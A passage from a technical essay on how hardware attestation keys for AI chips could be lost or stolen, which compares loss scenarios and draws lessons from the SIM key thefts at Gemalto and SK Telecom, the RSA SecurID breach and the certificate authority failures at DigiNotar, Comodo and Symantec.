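Replacing the secret is much harder, because the fuses that hold it are permanent. Phone owners have had a mild version of this problem. XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* explains that if a phone's factory key was revoked, only a repair by the manufacturer could fix it. If a GPU's secret is in fuses on its main piece of silicon, the owner would presumably need a new GPU.

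A PUF needs no fuses for its secret, as Bellemare notes, but it doesn't solve this problem either. The chip can use new helper data to compute a new key from the same physical pattern, but a thief who copied the pattern at the factory and sees that data can compute the same key.

A designer could leave spare fuses for a second secret, which the chip would generate after the first one leaked. Before certifying the new key, the vendor would have to make sure that the request came from the real chip, because a thief with the old secret could make an equally convincing one. The vendor would need evidence that the thief could not produce, such as proof from another secret in the chip that had not leaked. Without it, a trusted person would have to go to the data centre and watch the chip create its new key. That might be practical for a few hundred chips in one building, but hardly for a million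 around the world.

Google has made recovery easier for Android by keeping each phone's permanent private key out of routine use. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes how each phone generates a permanent key pair, and the factory uploads only the public key to Google. Once the phone is online, it generates new attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with the permanent private key. Google's servers check the request and issue certificates that generally last for up to two months.

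If a temporary attestation key leaks, its certificate soon expires. Google can also refuse to renew certificates for phones running software with a known flaw. But a thief who obtained the permanent secret could request new certificates just as the phone does, until Google stopped accepting the matching public key. Google splits the work so that the server checking the permanent key has no access to the new attestation keys. This protects phone owners from tracking, but it also prevents Google from tracing a misused key to a particular phone, which a vendor of AI chips would probably want to be able to do.

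### Seven losses compared

The table covers seven ways to lose control of chip identities, assuming that each chip has its own key pair and that verifiers trust the vendor's root. A master derivation secret is a single value from which the vendor can compute every device secret. A device registry is a list of genuine chips and their public keys, which the vendor or a verifier consults. The last column is about whether the vendor could fix the damage by re-certifying existing keys.

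| Loss | Identities affected | What a verifier would see | How someone might notice | Remedy | Would re-certifying the same key help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | One | A valid attestation from a real chip's identity | The copy and the original both report | Revoke that chip's certificate | No |
| Key database | Every chip in it | The same, for any chip in the database | Signs of a break-in, or collisions involving many chips | Revoke every chip whose entry the thief may have read | No |
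| Master derivation secret | Every chip that uses it, including chips not yet made | The same, for any of those chips | As for a database, though copying one short value may leave less trace | Use a new master secret for new chips and revoke the old chips | No |
| One site's issuing key | Any number of invented chips, with all the site's genuine chips under suspicion | A valid certificate for a chip that may not exist | Certificates that match no production record | Revoke the site's certificate and certify its genuine chips under a new key | Yes, if the vendor knows their public keys |
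| Root key | Any number, for every product under the root | A valid chain, possibly including invented authorities | An unfamiliar authority in the chain, or chips missing from production records | Replace the root in every verifier and rebuild the chains below it | Yes, on the same condition |
| Unauthorised use of an issuing key inside an HSM | As many as the HSM signed for | The same as for a stolen issuing key | More signatures than chips, or requests at odd times | Revoke the false certificates, or the issuing certificate if the log is incomplete | Only needed if the vendor revokes the issuing certificate, in which case yes |
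| False entry in a device registry | Usually one per entry | A valid certificate and a matching registry entry | An entry that matches no factory test record | Correct the registry and revoke certificates based on the false entry | Not for the false key. Yes for a genuine chip whose entry someone overwrote |

The first three losses expose secrets inside real chips, so re-certification can't repair them. They differ mainly in scale. A database of one million 256-bit secrets takes up 32 megabytes. A master derivation secret *K* can produce the same million secrets from 32 bytes, which would fit on a slip of paper. The secret for chip *i* is

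*S*ᵢ = *F*(*K*, *id*ᵢ),

where *F* is a one-way function and *id*ᵢ is the chip's identifier, which anyone may be able to read. A database stolen in March contains only the chips entered by March, whereas *K* also gives the thief every chip made with it afterwards.

In some systems, a thief with the master secret could also impersonate chips that don't exist. If the verifier uses *K* to compute each chip's secret, the thief can pick an unused identifier and compute a matching secret. With public-key attestation, the thief would still need a certificate for the new identity.

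How much someone can steal from a database depends heavily on how long the database is kept. Richardson describes a method in which a chip supplier puts a random seed into each chip and sends copies of the seeds, often by courier, to the company that builds the device. The chip and the company compute the same key pair from the seed. Once the company has certified the public key, it can destroy its copy of the seed. If it keeps the seeds for convenience instead, a thief who breaks in a week later can steal all of them. Richardson considers the transfer of seeds between the two companies the weakest part of this method.

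The next two losses, of a site's issuing key or the root key, expose no chip's secret. Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, in *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, an internet standard for connecting new equipment to a network, consider the theft of a manufacturer's key for signing device identities. Apart from possible false revocations, they see little risk to equipment already deployed or in the owner's own storeroom. The risk is greater for equipment from a warehouse the owner doesn't control, because the owner can no longer tell whether it is genuine. A data centre could similarly still recognise chips whose public keys it had recorded before the theft.

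A stolen root key is harder to deal with, because no higher authority can revoke it. Every verifier has to replace its own copy of the root certificate. When Google recently changed the Android attestation root, verifiers had to add the new root by 10 April 2026 or their checks would fail for most modern Android devices, according to Bayton, a website about managing Android devices. Google announced that change in advance. After a theft, verifiers would have to do the same work in a hurry, while forgeries under the old root still passed.

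The GPUs might need no changes, because the upper certificates that Gu and colleagues found in the H100's chain come from the driver. If the provisioner authority's key were still safe, Nvidia could presumably certify it under a new root and distribute the new upper certificates with a driver update. Recovery would be much harder if the stolen key also authorised firmware. Richardson warns that replacing the public key that devices use to check updates can mean recalling every device.

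Someone who misuses an issuing key inside an HSM can do the same things as someone who stole it, but only while they have access. Richardson treats this as a failure of authorisation. The key is still secret, so the CA doesn't have to replace it and can revoke the individual false certificates, provided it knows which ones are false. If the HSM has signed 250,040 certificates and the factory has shipped 250,000 chips, 40 certificates need an explanation. Most may belong to chips that failed a test after certification, and a few false ones could easily go unnoticed among them.

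Checking a chip against the registry would normally expose an invented one, but not if an insider has added a false entry for it. In the Android scheme, servers issue certificates based on the public keys that factories uploaded earlier. If an insider uploaded a laptop's public key, uncompromised servers would give the laptop valid certificates indefinitely. To catch this, the vendor would need to compare the registry with a record that the same insider couldn't change, such as the test results for each chip.

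### One million chips from four sites

Suppose a vendor makes one million chips, 250,000 at each of four sites. Each chip generates its own secret, and none of the secrets leak. Each site signs certificates for its chips with an issuing key that a higher authority has certified. A thief then copies one site's issuing key.

The vendor can stop the forgeries by revoking that site's certificate. The site's 250,000 genuine chips will then fail attestation too, although they can still run AI models. The other 750,000 chips are unaffected. If all four sites had shared an issuing key, revoking its certificate would have made all one million genuine chips fail attestation.

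The vendor could limit the damage further by using a different issuing key and certificate for each batch of 1,000 chips, which would give each site 250 batches. If the vendor knows the thief copied the key for one batch, it must strand only 1,000 chips, or 0.1% of the total. If it suspects *b* batches, it must strand 1,000*b* chips.

The number of stranded chips depends on how far the vendor can narrow down *b*. Say the site makes one batch a day and erases each key at the end of the day. If the thief had access for five days, at most five keys are at risk, so *b* is 5 and the vendor strands 5,000 chips. But if the site kept all the old keys and nobody knows which ones the thief copied, *b* is 250 and the vendor strands 250,000 chips, the same number as without batches.

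Each batch also needs its own key, not just its own certificate. If 250 issuing certificates contained the same public key, the thief could use the stolen private key with any of them, and revoking one would leave the other 249 usable. Richardson suggests asking a manufacturer how many identities each subordinate CA signs before it is retired, and how long it stays in service. The public descriptions of Nvidia's GPU certificates give neither figure.

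In this example, the vendor can eventually restore the stranded chips by looking up the public keys the site recorded at the factory, confirming that they belong to genuine chips, and signing new certificates. If the thief had instead copied the 250,000 device secrets, the vendor could not restore the chips this way, and batching the certificates would not help.

Vendors may be slow to revoke keys when doing so would strand so many valuable chips. At $30,000 each, the 250,000 stranded chips would be worth $7.5 billion. Android has a similar problem because many phones share each older attestation key, so revoking one can cut off a whole batch of honest users. A-SIT Plus reports that Google considers how many devices a revocation would affect. Pritikin and colleagues discuss a related theft that would require the manufacturer to update every device in its warehouses, at potentially ruinous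 expense. They suggest that the manufacturer "might be reluctant to admit this possibility". A regulator that relied on the vendor to announce thefts might therefore hear about them late.

### Why the date on a certificate proves little

Now suppose the site makes 1,000 chips a day for 250 days and uses a single issuing key for all 250,000. The thief copies the key at the end of day 200, but the vendor discovers the theft only after day 250. Ideally, the vendor would reject only certificates dated after day 200, so that the first 200,000 chips stayed trusted.

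Unfortunately, whoever signs a certificate also chooses its date. The signature is

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *id*‖*pk*‖*date*‖*serial*),

where *sk* is the issuing key, and the other terms are the chip's identifier, its public key, the date of issue and the certificate's serial number. The verifier can confirm that someone with *sk* signed these four items together, but not when they did it. On day 210 the thief can sign a certificate dated day 150, and it will look just like one that the site really issued on day 150. The nonce doesn't help, because it shows only that the attestation is recent.

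The vendor therefore needs a record of issued certificates that the holder of the issuing key cannot change. Each day the site could send the hash of every new certificate to an outside organisation, which would record when it arrived. The hashes for 250,000 certificates would take up about 8 megabytes. After the theft, the vendor can use the list of hashes that had arrived by the end of day 200, which includes the genuine certificates from that period but no backdated ones. The vendor can then revoke the site's certificate and quickly re-certify the 200,000 keys on the list. That leaves 50,000 chips to check against test results and other factory records.

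If the vendor doesn't know when the theft happened, it has to assume the earliest plausible date, and each day earlier adds 1,000 chips to check. The record also has to be kept where the thief can't edit it, which may rule out the CA's own server. Website CAs already submit certificates to public logs, and chip vendors could adapt the idea.

Even a perfect record shows only that a certificate existed by a certain day. If a bribed operator had a false certificate signed on day 150, its hash would be in the record along with the genuine ones. To find it, the vendor would still have to check whether the site made a chip with that public key.

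Erasing each batch's issuing key also prevents backdating, provided that nobody copied the key first. But Richardson notes that a CA without its key cannot sign new revocation lists or status answers, and that all its certificates become invalid once the old lists and answers expire. So before erasing a batch key, the vendor should use it to authorize a separate server to sign status answers, as OCSP allows. Otherwise the erasure could leave 1,000 chips without valid certificates.

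## What do the thefts of SIM card keys show?

A SIM card is a small chip that identifies a phone to its mobile network. The card holds a secret key, and the network operator needs a copy to check the card's responses. Card makers therefore produce keys by the million and send them to other companies. Both intelligence agencies and unidentified hackers have stolen these keys in bulk.

### Why the operator needs a copy

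When a phone connects, the network and the card go through an exchange much like attestation:

1. The phone sends its subscriber number, known as an IMSI.
2. The operator looks up the card's secret key *K* in its subscriber database, picks a random number *r* and sends *r* to the phone.
3. The card computes a response *a* = *F*₁(*K*, *r*) and a session key *c* = *F*₂(*K*, *r*). It sends back *a* and keeps *c*.
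4. The operator computes both values from its own copy of *K*. If *a* matches, it accepts the card, and the phone and network encrypt their traffic with *c*.

Unlike a verifier with a public key, the operator checks the response by computing it itself, so anyone who can check a SIM card can also impersonate it. The operator also sends the random number *r* unencrypted, so someone who records a call and obtains *K* years later can compute *c* and decrypt the recording.

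Mobile operators rarely make their own SIM cards. They buy them with the keys already loaded, according to The Intercept (2015). The largest maker at the time was Gemalto, a French-Dutch company that produced about 2 billion cards a year for some 450 operators. In 2011, it sent 450,000 cards from its plant in Mexico to Deutsche Telekom in one shipment. The buyer also needs a file with every card's key. Card makers could send the file by courier, but more often used email or ordinary internet file transfer.

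### Keys intercepted on the way to operators

The Intercept based its article on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The most informative is *PCS Harvesting at Scale* (2010), an internal report by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ analysts already regularly searched the agency's large store of intercepted messages by hand for lists of SIM keys, and the report describes a trial of software to automate this. The keys often had only weak encryption, which GCHQ could break, and occasionally had none.

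The trial covered six periods of about two weeks each, from 30 December 2009 to 25 March 2010, and found roughly 106,000 keys. About 85,000 of them came from a single period, and almost all of those belonged to one Somali operator. GCHQ had no particular interest in Somalia and passed those keys to the NSA. The other five periods each produced between about 500 and 9,000 keys.

Larger figures are less certain. A slide in GCHQ's *CCNE Successes January 10 March 10 Trial* credits the trial with 300,000 keys for a Somali provider, more than three times the number in the report. The Intercept writes that the agencies harvested millions of keys in these three months. That seems to refer to GCHQ's totals from all sources, which the report charts next to the trial's results. Those totals include keys from partners, who may have collected some of them earlier, and keys from what GCHQ calls "Ki generation"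 (Ki is the industry's name for *K*).

The most worrying detail for anyone who provisions chips is probably GCHQ's note that a small number of Ki keys can often serve as seeds for much larger batches. GCHQ doesn't explain how this works, and it should be impossible if each key is independently random. It should also be impossible if a maker computes the keys from a well-protected master secret with a good one-way function, because the keys would not reveal the secret. Presumably some companies had produced keys with a pattern that GCHQ could work out, or GCHQ had obtained some of the master secrets.

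The people who exposed the keys don't appear to have been corrupt. *CCNE Email Harvesting January 10 March 10 Trial* reproduces an exchange in which staff try to find out why some sample cards fail to authenticate, and one asks the other for the decrypted value of a key. An engineer who suspects that two copies of a shared secret differ has an obvious reason to compare them. If the cards used public-key attestation, the engineer could compare public keys and certificates instead, which would be useless to an eavesdropper.

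GCHQ also counted how often each kind of organisation appeared in the messages that contained keys. Network equipment makers accounted for 743 of 1,719 appearances, operators for 603, general email providers for 298 and SIM suppliers for only 38. The analysts had expected suppliers to appear more often and thought stronger encryption might explain the low number. The highest-scoring address belonged to someone at Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. So even if a card maker protected its own files well, its keys could still leak from other companies that had to handle them.

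### The break-in at Gemalto

GCHQ also targeted Gemalto itself, with support from the NSA. It read employees' emails to find people who might have access to the systems that generated keys, and it acquired the passwords to some employees' Facebook accounts. For example, it picked out an employee in Thailand because he was sending encrypted files, which suggested that their contents were valuable. *DAPINO GAMMA Gemalto Yuaawaa Wiki*, an internal GCHQ page, describes how analysts identified a technical consultant in Prague and then looked up which colleagues had received the same email.

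A planning page from the operation, *DAPINO GAMMA CNE Presence and IPT keys*, lists GCHQ's next aims, which were to reach the central data stores at Gemalto's French headquarters and find a way into one or more personalisation centres, the sites that write keys into cards. GCHQ also planned to start targeting a German competitor, Giesecke & Devrient. The Intercept dates this work to 2011. The agencies could have tried to bribe or blackmail an employee, but hacking carried less risk of exposure and gave them a chance to use an insider's access without the insider's knowledge.

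The main evidence that the break-in succeeded is a slide in GCHQ's *CNE access to core mobile networks*. It records that GCHQ had planted malware on several Gemalto machines and that staff "believe we have their entire network". It also lists operators' authentication servers as a source of keys. None of the published documents states how many keys were taken from inside Gemalto's systems. The published figures are for keys that the interception programme collected from many companies.

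Gemalto (2015) published its findings on 25 February, six days after the article, and concluded that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". In June 2010 its security team had noticed someone trying to spy on the office network at a French site. In July it found that someone was sending a customer fake emails from Gemalto addresses, with malicious attachments. It also detected several attempts around the same time to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers. Gemalto could not identify the attackers at the time.

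Gemalto nevertheless denied that the attacks could have led to a massive theft of keys. It said the attackers had reached only its office networks, which did not store keys, and that it had found no breach of the separate networks that did. It also said it had widely introduced a secure system for sending keys to customers before 2010, with only rare exceptions.

Some of Gemalto's other points are persuasive. It said that it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one. If so, about four-fifths of the keys in GCHQ's trial did not come from Gemalto. It also pointed out that GCHQ's list of Gemalto's personalisation centres included Japan, Colombia and Italy, where it had none at the time.

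Gemalto's evidence that only 2% of key exchanges came from SIM suppliers is weaker. The figure it cited, 38 out of 1,719, was GCHQ's count of appearances in messages, not of keys. GCHQ warned that its method gave a low score to a message with a very large number of keys in one block. The 2% of appearances could therefore have involved much more, or much less, than 2% of the keys.

The evidence from Pakistan is also mixed. GCHQ's automated search found nothing useful for two Pakistani operators, Mobilink and Telenor. Gemalto said that it was using its secure transfer system with Pakistani operators at the time, which could explain why the search failed. But GCHQ wrote that its targeting might have been poor. GCHQ also already had a store of keys from both operators, so even if secure transfer defeated this search, it had not stopped GCHQ from getting keys some other way.

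Outside experts mostly criticized Gemalto's investigation as a whole rather than any one finding. In The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015), Ronald Prins of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT said that a true forensic investigation of such a complex network was not possible in the time available. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union thought that Gemalto had merely asked its security team which attacks it had noticed. The objection is serious because the most skilled intruders are the least likely to appear in the records. It is a reason to doubt Gemalto's denial, but it is not evidence that GCHQ reached the keys, and whether GCHQ did so is still unknown.

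Gemalto also claimed that stolen keys would only let the agencies spy on 2G calls, because 3G and 4G cards had additional protection. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called this flatly incorrect, because no encryption works once its keys are stolen. Gemalto could be right only if the thieves needed another secret they didn't have. GCHQ's report proposed extending the automated search to 3G keys, so the agency seems to have thought 3G was worth pursuing.

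Gemalto took no legal action, saying its conclusions would be hard to prove in court. Some operators did respond, including Deutsche Telekom, which changed the encryption algorithms on its Gemalto cards.

### SK Telecom's database

In the 2025 breach at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, hackers took the keys from the operator's subscriber servers, not from a card factory. These servers hold the copies that the network uses every day. The government investigated at length and published its findings, so the basic facts are much less disputed than in Gemalto's case.

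Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) reports the investigators' final results. They checked all 42,605 of SKT's servers and found malware on 28. The hackers took 9.82 gigabytes of SIM data in April 2025, covering about 26.96 million subscriber numbers. The Asia Business Daily's *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results* (2025) reports that the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), counted 23,244,649 people. The totals probably differ because one person can have more than one subscriber number.

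The stolen data included the SIM authentication keys, which SK Telecom had stored without encryption. Its competitors LG U+ and KT had encrypted theirs since 2011 and 2014 respectively, according to CyberInsider. The hackers got into the subscriber servers using login details that SK Telecom had stored, also unencrypted, on a server in its management network. Encrypting the SIM keys would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because an operator has to decrypt them to authenticate phones, and an intruder with sufficient access might have reached the decryption system too.

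The hackers first entered SK Telecom's systems on 6 August 2021, about three years and eight months before the theft came to light. The company missed a chance to find them in February 2022, when a server restarted abnormally. Its staff checked only one of the server's six logs, and the ministry said the other five would have revealed malware on a subscriber server. The company did not report the incident, although the law required it to.

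Investigators also had trouble dating the intrusion. In May 2025, they believed the first malware dated from 15 June 2022 (Kan, 2025, *Nearly 27 million mobile fingerprints leaked in South Korean telecom data breach*). By July, they had revised the date to ten months earlier. There were no logs for about two and a half years, so they could not rule out an earlier leak of other data. A chip vendor would need a much more reliable date to revoke only the certificates issued after a break-in.

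Investigators found no evidence that anyone had cloned a card. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT Subscriber Phone Numbers and Identification Keys Leaked* describes a defence that compares the identifier of the phone trying to connect with the one on record for that subscriber. This would catch a cloned card in an unfamiliar phone, unless the thief knew the recorded identifier and could imitate it. A verifier of AI chips could similarly look for a familiar device key in an unfamiliar server.

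SK Telecom offered every customer a new SIM card with a new secret key. It began on 28 April and, according to The Asia Business Daily, had replaced 2.1 million cards by 18 May, less than 10% of the total. At that rate, replacing all of them would have taken more than seven months. SIM cards are cheap and customers can swap them in a minute, but replacing GPUs would be far more expensive.

The government ordered SK Telecom to let customers leave without paying termination fees. The ministry also planned to refer the company for criminal investigation for breaching an order to preserve evidence, according to MLex's *South Korea holds SK Telecom liable for massive USIM data leak* (2025). In August the PIPC fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won (about $97 million), its largest fine on a single company, according to The Korea Times' *SK Telecom fined $97 mil. over April data breach* (2025). SK Telecom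 has challenged the fine in court.

### The seeds that RSA kept

RSA, an American security company, sold small electronic tokens called SecurID, which showed a new login code about once a minute. Each token computed its code from the time and a secret seed stored inside it. The customer's server had a copy of the seed and computed the same code. Around 40 million tokens were in use in March 2011, when RSA announced that hackers had stolen information related to SecurID.

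RSA did not say publicly at the time whether the hackers had taken seeds. Andy Greenberg's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* (Wired, 2021), which draws on interviews with former employees, reports that they took them. Every 15 minutes, a machine collected seeds from a server known as the seed warehouse so that staff could encrypt them, put them on discs and send them to customers. RSA kept copies in case a customer's disc or server failed. The hackers reached the warehouse through the machine that was allowed to connect to it, and apparently copied everything.

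In June 2011 RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Lockheed said it had lost no customer, programme or employee data. RSA then offered replacement tokens to many of its customers, and its parent company, EMC, set aside $66 million to deal with the breach.

SK Telecom needed its copies of the keys every time a phone connected. RSA's copies were only a convenience, because its customers could check codes without RSA. By keeping them, RSA put tokens it had sold years earlier at risk from a break-in at its offices.

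### Does the comparison hold for AI chips?

What the thefts show about chip attestation depends on whether anyone outside the chip keeps a copy of the secret. The table compares SIM cards and SecurID tokens with two ways of running public-key attestation.

| | Shared secret | Public key, with on-chip generation | Public key, with secrets kept by the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs | Every device's secret | The vendor's root certificate, and perhaps a list of public keys | The same as with on-chip generation |
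| What a thief could do with a copy of the verifier's database | Impersonate every device in it | Impersonate none of the chips | Impersonate none of the chips |
| What a thief could do with a copy of the vendor's device records | Impersonate every device whose secret the vendor kept | Impersonate none of the chips | Impersonate every chip whose secret is in the records or can be computed from them |
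| What the files sent between companies need | Secrecy and protection from alteration | Protection from alteration | Protection from alteration, plus secrecy if any file contains secrets |

If each GPU generates its own secret and the design works, most of what happened in these three cases could not happen to the GPU. A spy who intercepted the factory's files or a hacker who spent four years inside a regulator's database would get only public keys.

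Key injection can expose chips to the same risk. If a vendor sent its chips' secrets to another company in weakly protected files, as some SIM card makers did, an eavesdropper could collect them in bulk. If the vendor also kept the secrets, or a master secret that can recreate them, they would stay at risk long after the chips were sold, as RSA's seeds did. Intel's store of provisioning keys for SGX created a similar risk.

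Generating keys on the chip does not always remove every shared secret. OpenTitan's chip shares an authentication key with the provisioning appliance, much as a SIM card shares a key with its carrier, though on a smaller scale. The vendor has to get that key safely to both the chip and the appliance, and engineers investigating why a chip failed the appliance's check might be tempted to email each other the key.

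## What do break-ins and misconduct at certificate authorities show?

Even a chip that generates its own secret needs a certificate authority (CA) to certify its public key. The best evidence of how CAs fail comes from the web, where browser makers have publicly investigated these failures since at least 2011.

A web CA does much the same job as a chip vendor's issuing system. When someone opens Gmail, Google's server presents a certificate for mail.google.com. The browser accepts it if it leads back to a CA that the browser's maker has approved. An attacker can impersonate Google by getting any approved CA to sign one false certificate, without stealing the CA's issuing key. A chip vendor's issuing system can be abused in the same way.

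### The intruder at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and government services. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to create hundreds of false certificates. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the security firm Fox-IT, which copied the disks of 265 DigiNotar systems.

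DigiNotar kept its main CA servers and their HSM in a room that staff entered through interlocking doors, with a hand scan and a PIN. Two people had to approve an ordinary request before the CA software signed it. But the servers were on a network, so the intruder could work remotely. The intruder could also skip the approval step by operating the CA servers directly.

On 17 June the intruder broke into two public web servers that were running outdated software with known flaws. From there the intruder reached a database server in the office network and, by 1 July, the protected segment that contained the CA servers. Fox-IT never fully established how the intruder got into the protected segment, partly because it did not examine the workstation that showed the first suspicious traffic in that segment. The intruder eventually gained control of all eight CA servers.

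Nothing in the investigation suggests that the intruder extracted an issuing key from the HSM. An employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN before the HSM would sign with a key, which would have been a good defence if staff had activated the keys only when they needed them. But six of the eight servers automatically signed lists of revoked certificates, which required active keys, so their keys were left active and the intruder could use them.

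DigiNotar had no record of when the smartcards had been in use. It could say only that one card, for the CA that issued certificates for shop payments, had been in a vault the whole time. Fox-IT felt able to clear only that CA.

The intruder began trying to issue certificates on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. Fox-IT found traces of 531 false certificates, including 25 for the CIA's website and others for names such as Google, Facebook, Skype and Mossad.

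The true number may be higher, because the CA servers kept their logs on their own disks, where the intruder could alter them. Fox-IT could find only 333 of the 531 certificates. It also found 236 serial numbers that it could not match to any certificate or log entry, although software errors might explain some of them.

Fox-IT also could not rule out that the intruder had made near-duplicates of genuine certificates, with the same serial numbers and dates but different public keys. It concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, even one dated before the break-in.

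### From discovery to bankruptcy

DigiNotar had an automatic daily test that compared its office records with the certificates its servers had issued. The test had stopped working, and when staff got it running again on 19 July, it found certificates that nobody had ordered.

Over the next eight days, DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and consulted a security company. On 28 July it discovered that someone in Iran had checked the status of one of these certificates. Even so, by the end of the month it believed it had the incident under control, and the public had heard nothing about it.

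DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every address of the form *.google.com. Its serial number was in a database file that somebody had deleted from the server. In August, attackers used this certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. They probably fed false addresses to the servers that browsers use to look up websites, so that people trying to reach Gmail arrived at a fake site. The attackers could have collected passwords and read stored email.

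Many of the victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar's status server whether the certificate was still good. Between 30 July and 29 August, the server returned "good" 654,313 times to 298,140 internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran. The number of victims is uncertain because several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't check. The OCSP standard allowed the server to return "good" even though DigiNotar's office records contained no such certificate.

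The large-scale interception began on 4 August, 16 days after DigiNotar found the first false certificates. If DigiNotar had warned browser makers in July, they could probably have blocked its certificates before most victims were affected.

The warning came instead from a Gmail user in Iran, who posted on a Google forum on 28 August that Chrome wouldn't open the site. Chrome applied an extra check to certificates for Google's websites, so it rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. The next day DigiNotar tried to revoke the certificate but couldn't find it in its software, so staff had to create another with the same serial number and revoke that one.

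On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its status server to return "revoked" for any serial number missing from its office records. Two days later the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company and moved to take over its operations. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then dropped it. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

### A partner's password at Comodo

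A script on one of DigiNotar's CA servers contained a signature that investigators recognised from a break-in at another CA, Comodo, in March 2011. Comodo relied on outside companies, called registration authorities, to check applicants and submit requests for certificates. The intruder got into a user account at one of these companies, created a new login and ordered nine certificates for seven domains, including Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft's login page.

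Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) stresses that neither its own CA systems nor the keys in its HSMs were compromised. That seems true but is not very reassuring. Comodo's system signed all nine requests because they came from an account authorized to make them.

Comodo knew that the intruder had received at least one of the certificates. It revoked all nine as soon as it discovered them, and its status server already listed that one as revoked when someone first tested it. Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack, because most of the traffic came from Iran and the targets were communication services rather than banks. It acknowledged that this evidence was circumstantial.

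For a chip vendor, the equivalent of Comodo's partner would be any factory or test house that can request certificates over a network. Someone who stole a factory's login could obtain certificates for chips that don't exist, even if the vendor's issuing key stayed safe at headquarters.

### How Certificate Transparency works

DigiNotar's false certificates remained secret for weeks because nobody outside the company had a list of what it had signed. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the break-in was a wake-up call that motivated Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. It works like this:

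1. The CA signs a preliminary version of a certificate, called a pre-certificate, and submits it to several logs. Different organisations run the logs, including Google and Cloudflare.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp. This is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually a day.
3. The CA puts the timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
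4. Each log adds the new entry to the end of its list and publishes a signed fingerprint of the whole list.
5. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the timestamps. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs.
6. Website owners, or monitoring services that work for them, search the logs for certificates that they didn't order.

The fingerprint in step 4 makes it hard for a log to change its history. Suppose the log contains four certificates with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The log combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left:

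*R*₄ = H(H(*h*₁‖*h*₂)‖H(*h*₃‖*h*₄)).

After two more certificates arrive, the new fingerprint is

*R*₆ = H(*R*₄‖H(*h*₅‖*h*₆)).

Someone who saved *R*₄ can request H(*h*₅‖*h*₆) from the log, compute *R*₆ and compare it with the published value. If the log had removed or altered one of the first four certificates, the values would not match. An intruder who controlled a CA's servers could delete the CA's own records, as happened at DigiNotar, but could not erase the same certificates from the public logs without being detected.

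The timestamp is weaker evidence than the fingerprint because it is only a promise to add the certificate to the log, and a dishonest log operator could sign it and never add the certificate. When a browser requires timestamps from two logs, the operators of both would have to break that promise.

With Certificate Transparency, a CA can still sign a false certificate, but an attacker must publish it to fool these browsers. The system then relies on someone to notice it.

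### Symantec's test certificates

In September 2015, Google noticed a pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com that it had not requested. One of Symantec's brands had issued it. Symantec, a US security company, was then one of the largest CAs. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the pre-certificate in the public logs and that it came from Symantec's internal testing. It was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think anyone had used it against the public.

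Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google then found several more with "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). The logs were only a partial public record, but they included certificates that Symantec had missed when it had its own files to search. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, as well as 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

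Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* traces the practice back to 2009. Symantec fired three people. It said most of the certificates were issued because it had kept using unregistered names after the industry's rules changed in 2014. It also said that some quality-assurance staff could use old tools to obtain test certificates without review, and that employees who were supposed to verify requests did not always complete the checks when the request came from a colleague.

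These employees don't seem to have wanted to impersonate anyone, but a corrupt colleague could have used the same shortcuts. The risk would depend on whether staff could also get the matching secret keys. Symantec claimed that its tool had never exposed secret keys to employees, and Sleevi asked for an outside audit to check this. Mozilla, however, writes that Symantec's staff would have had access to the keys.

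Symantec's auditors found wider problems in the same period. Unauthorised employees could issue certificates, staff had failed to review system logs, and the company had not renewed background checks on trusted personnel. Symantec discovered the unauthorised access in September 2015 but did not fully remove it until June 2016.

In another case, Symantec had allowed four partners to approve and issue certificates in its name. *Issue T*, Symantec's account of the case, dates the discovery of the problem to 19 January 2017, when the independent researcher Andrew Ayer published his findings. The investigation that followed confirmed 127 improper certificates from one partner, the South Korean company CrossCert. Some contained domain names that CrossCert had not checked, and others had typing errors or the word "test" where a company's details should have been.

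CrossCert employees had issued some of these by overriding warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. It relied mainly on annual audits to supervise its partners. But CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec didn't notice until it investigated in 2017. The audit of another partner, Certsuperior, had found that untrusted staff could issue certificates.

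The certificates also did not show which partner had approved them. If each partner had used its own issuing key, browsers could have rejected CrossCert's certificates and kept the others. Instead, Symantec had to re-examine more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert, and it reviewed over 20,000 from the other partners using logs the partners themselves had kept.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

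The logs worked well when Google was monitoring them. In 2025 they exposed false certificates for another large technology company, but only after a long delay.

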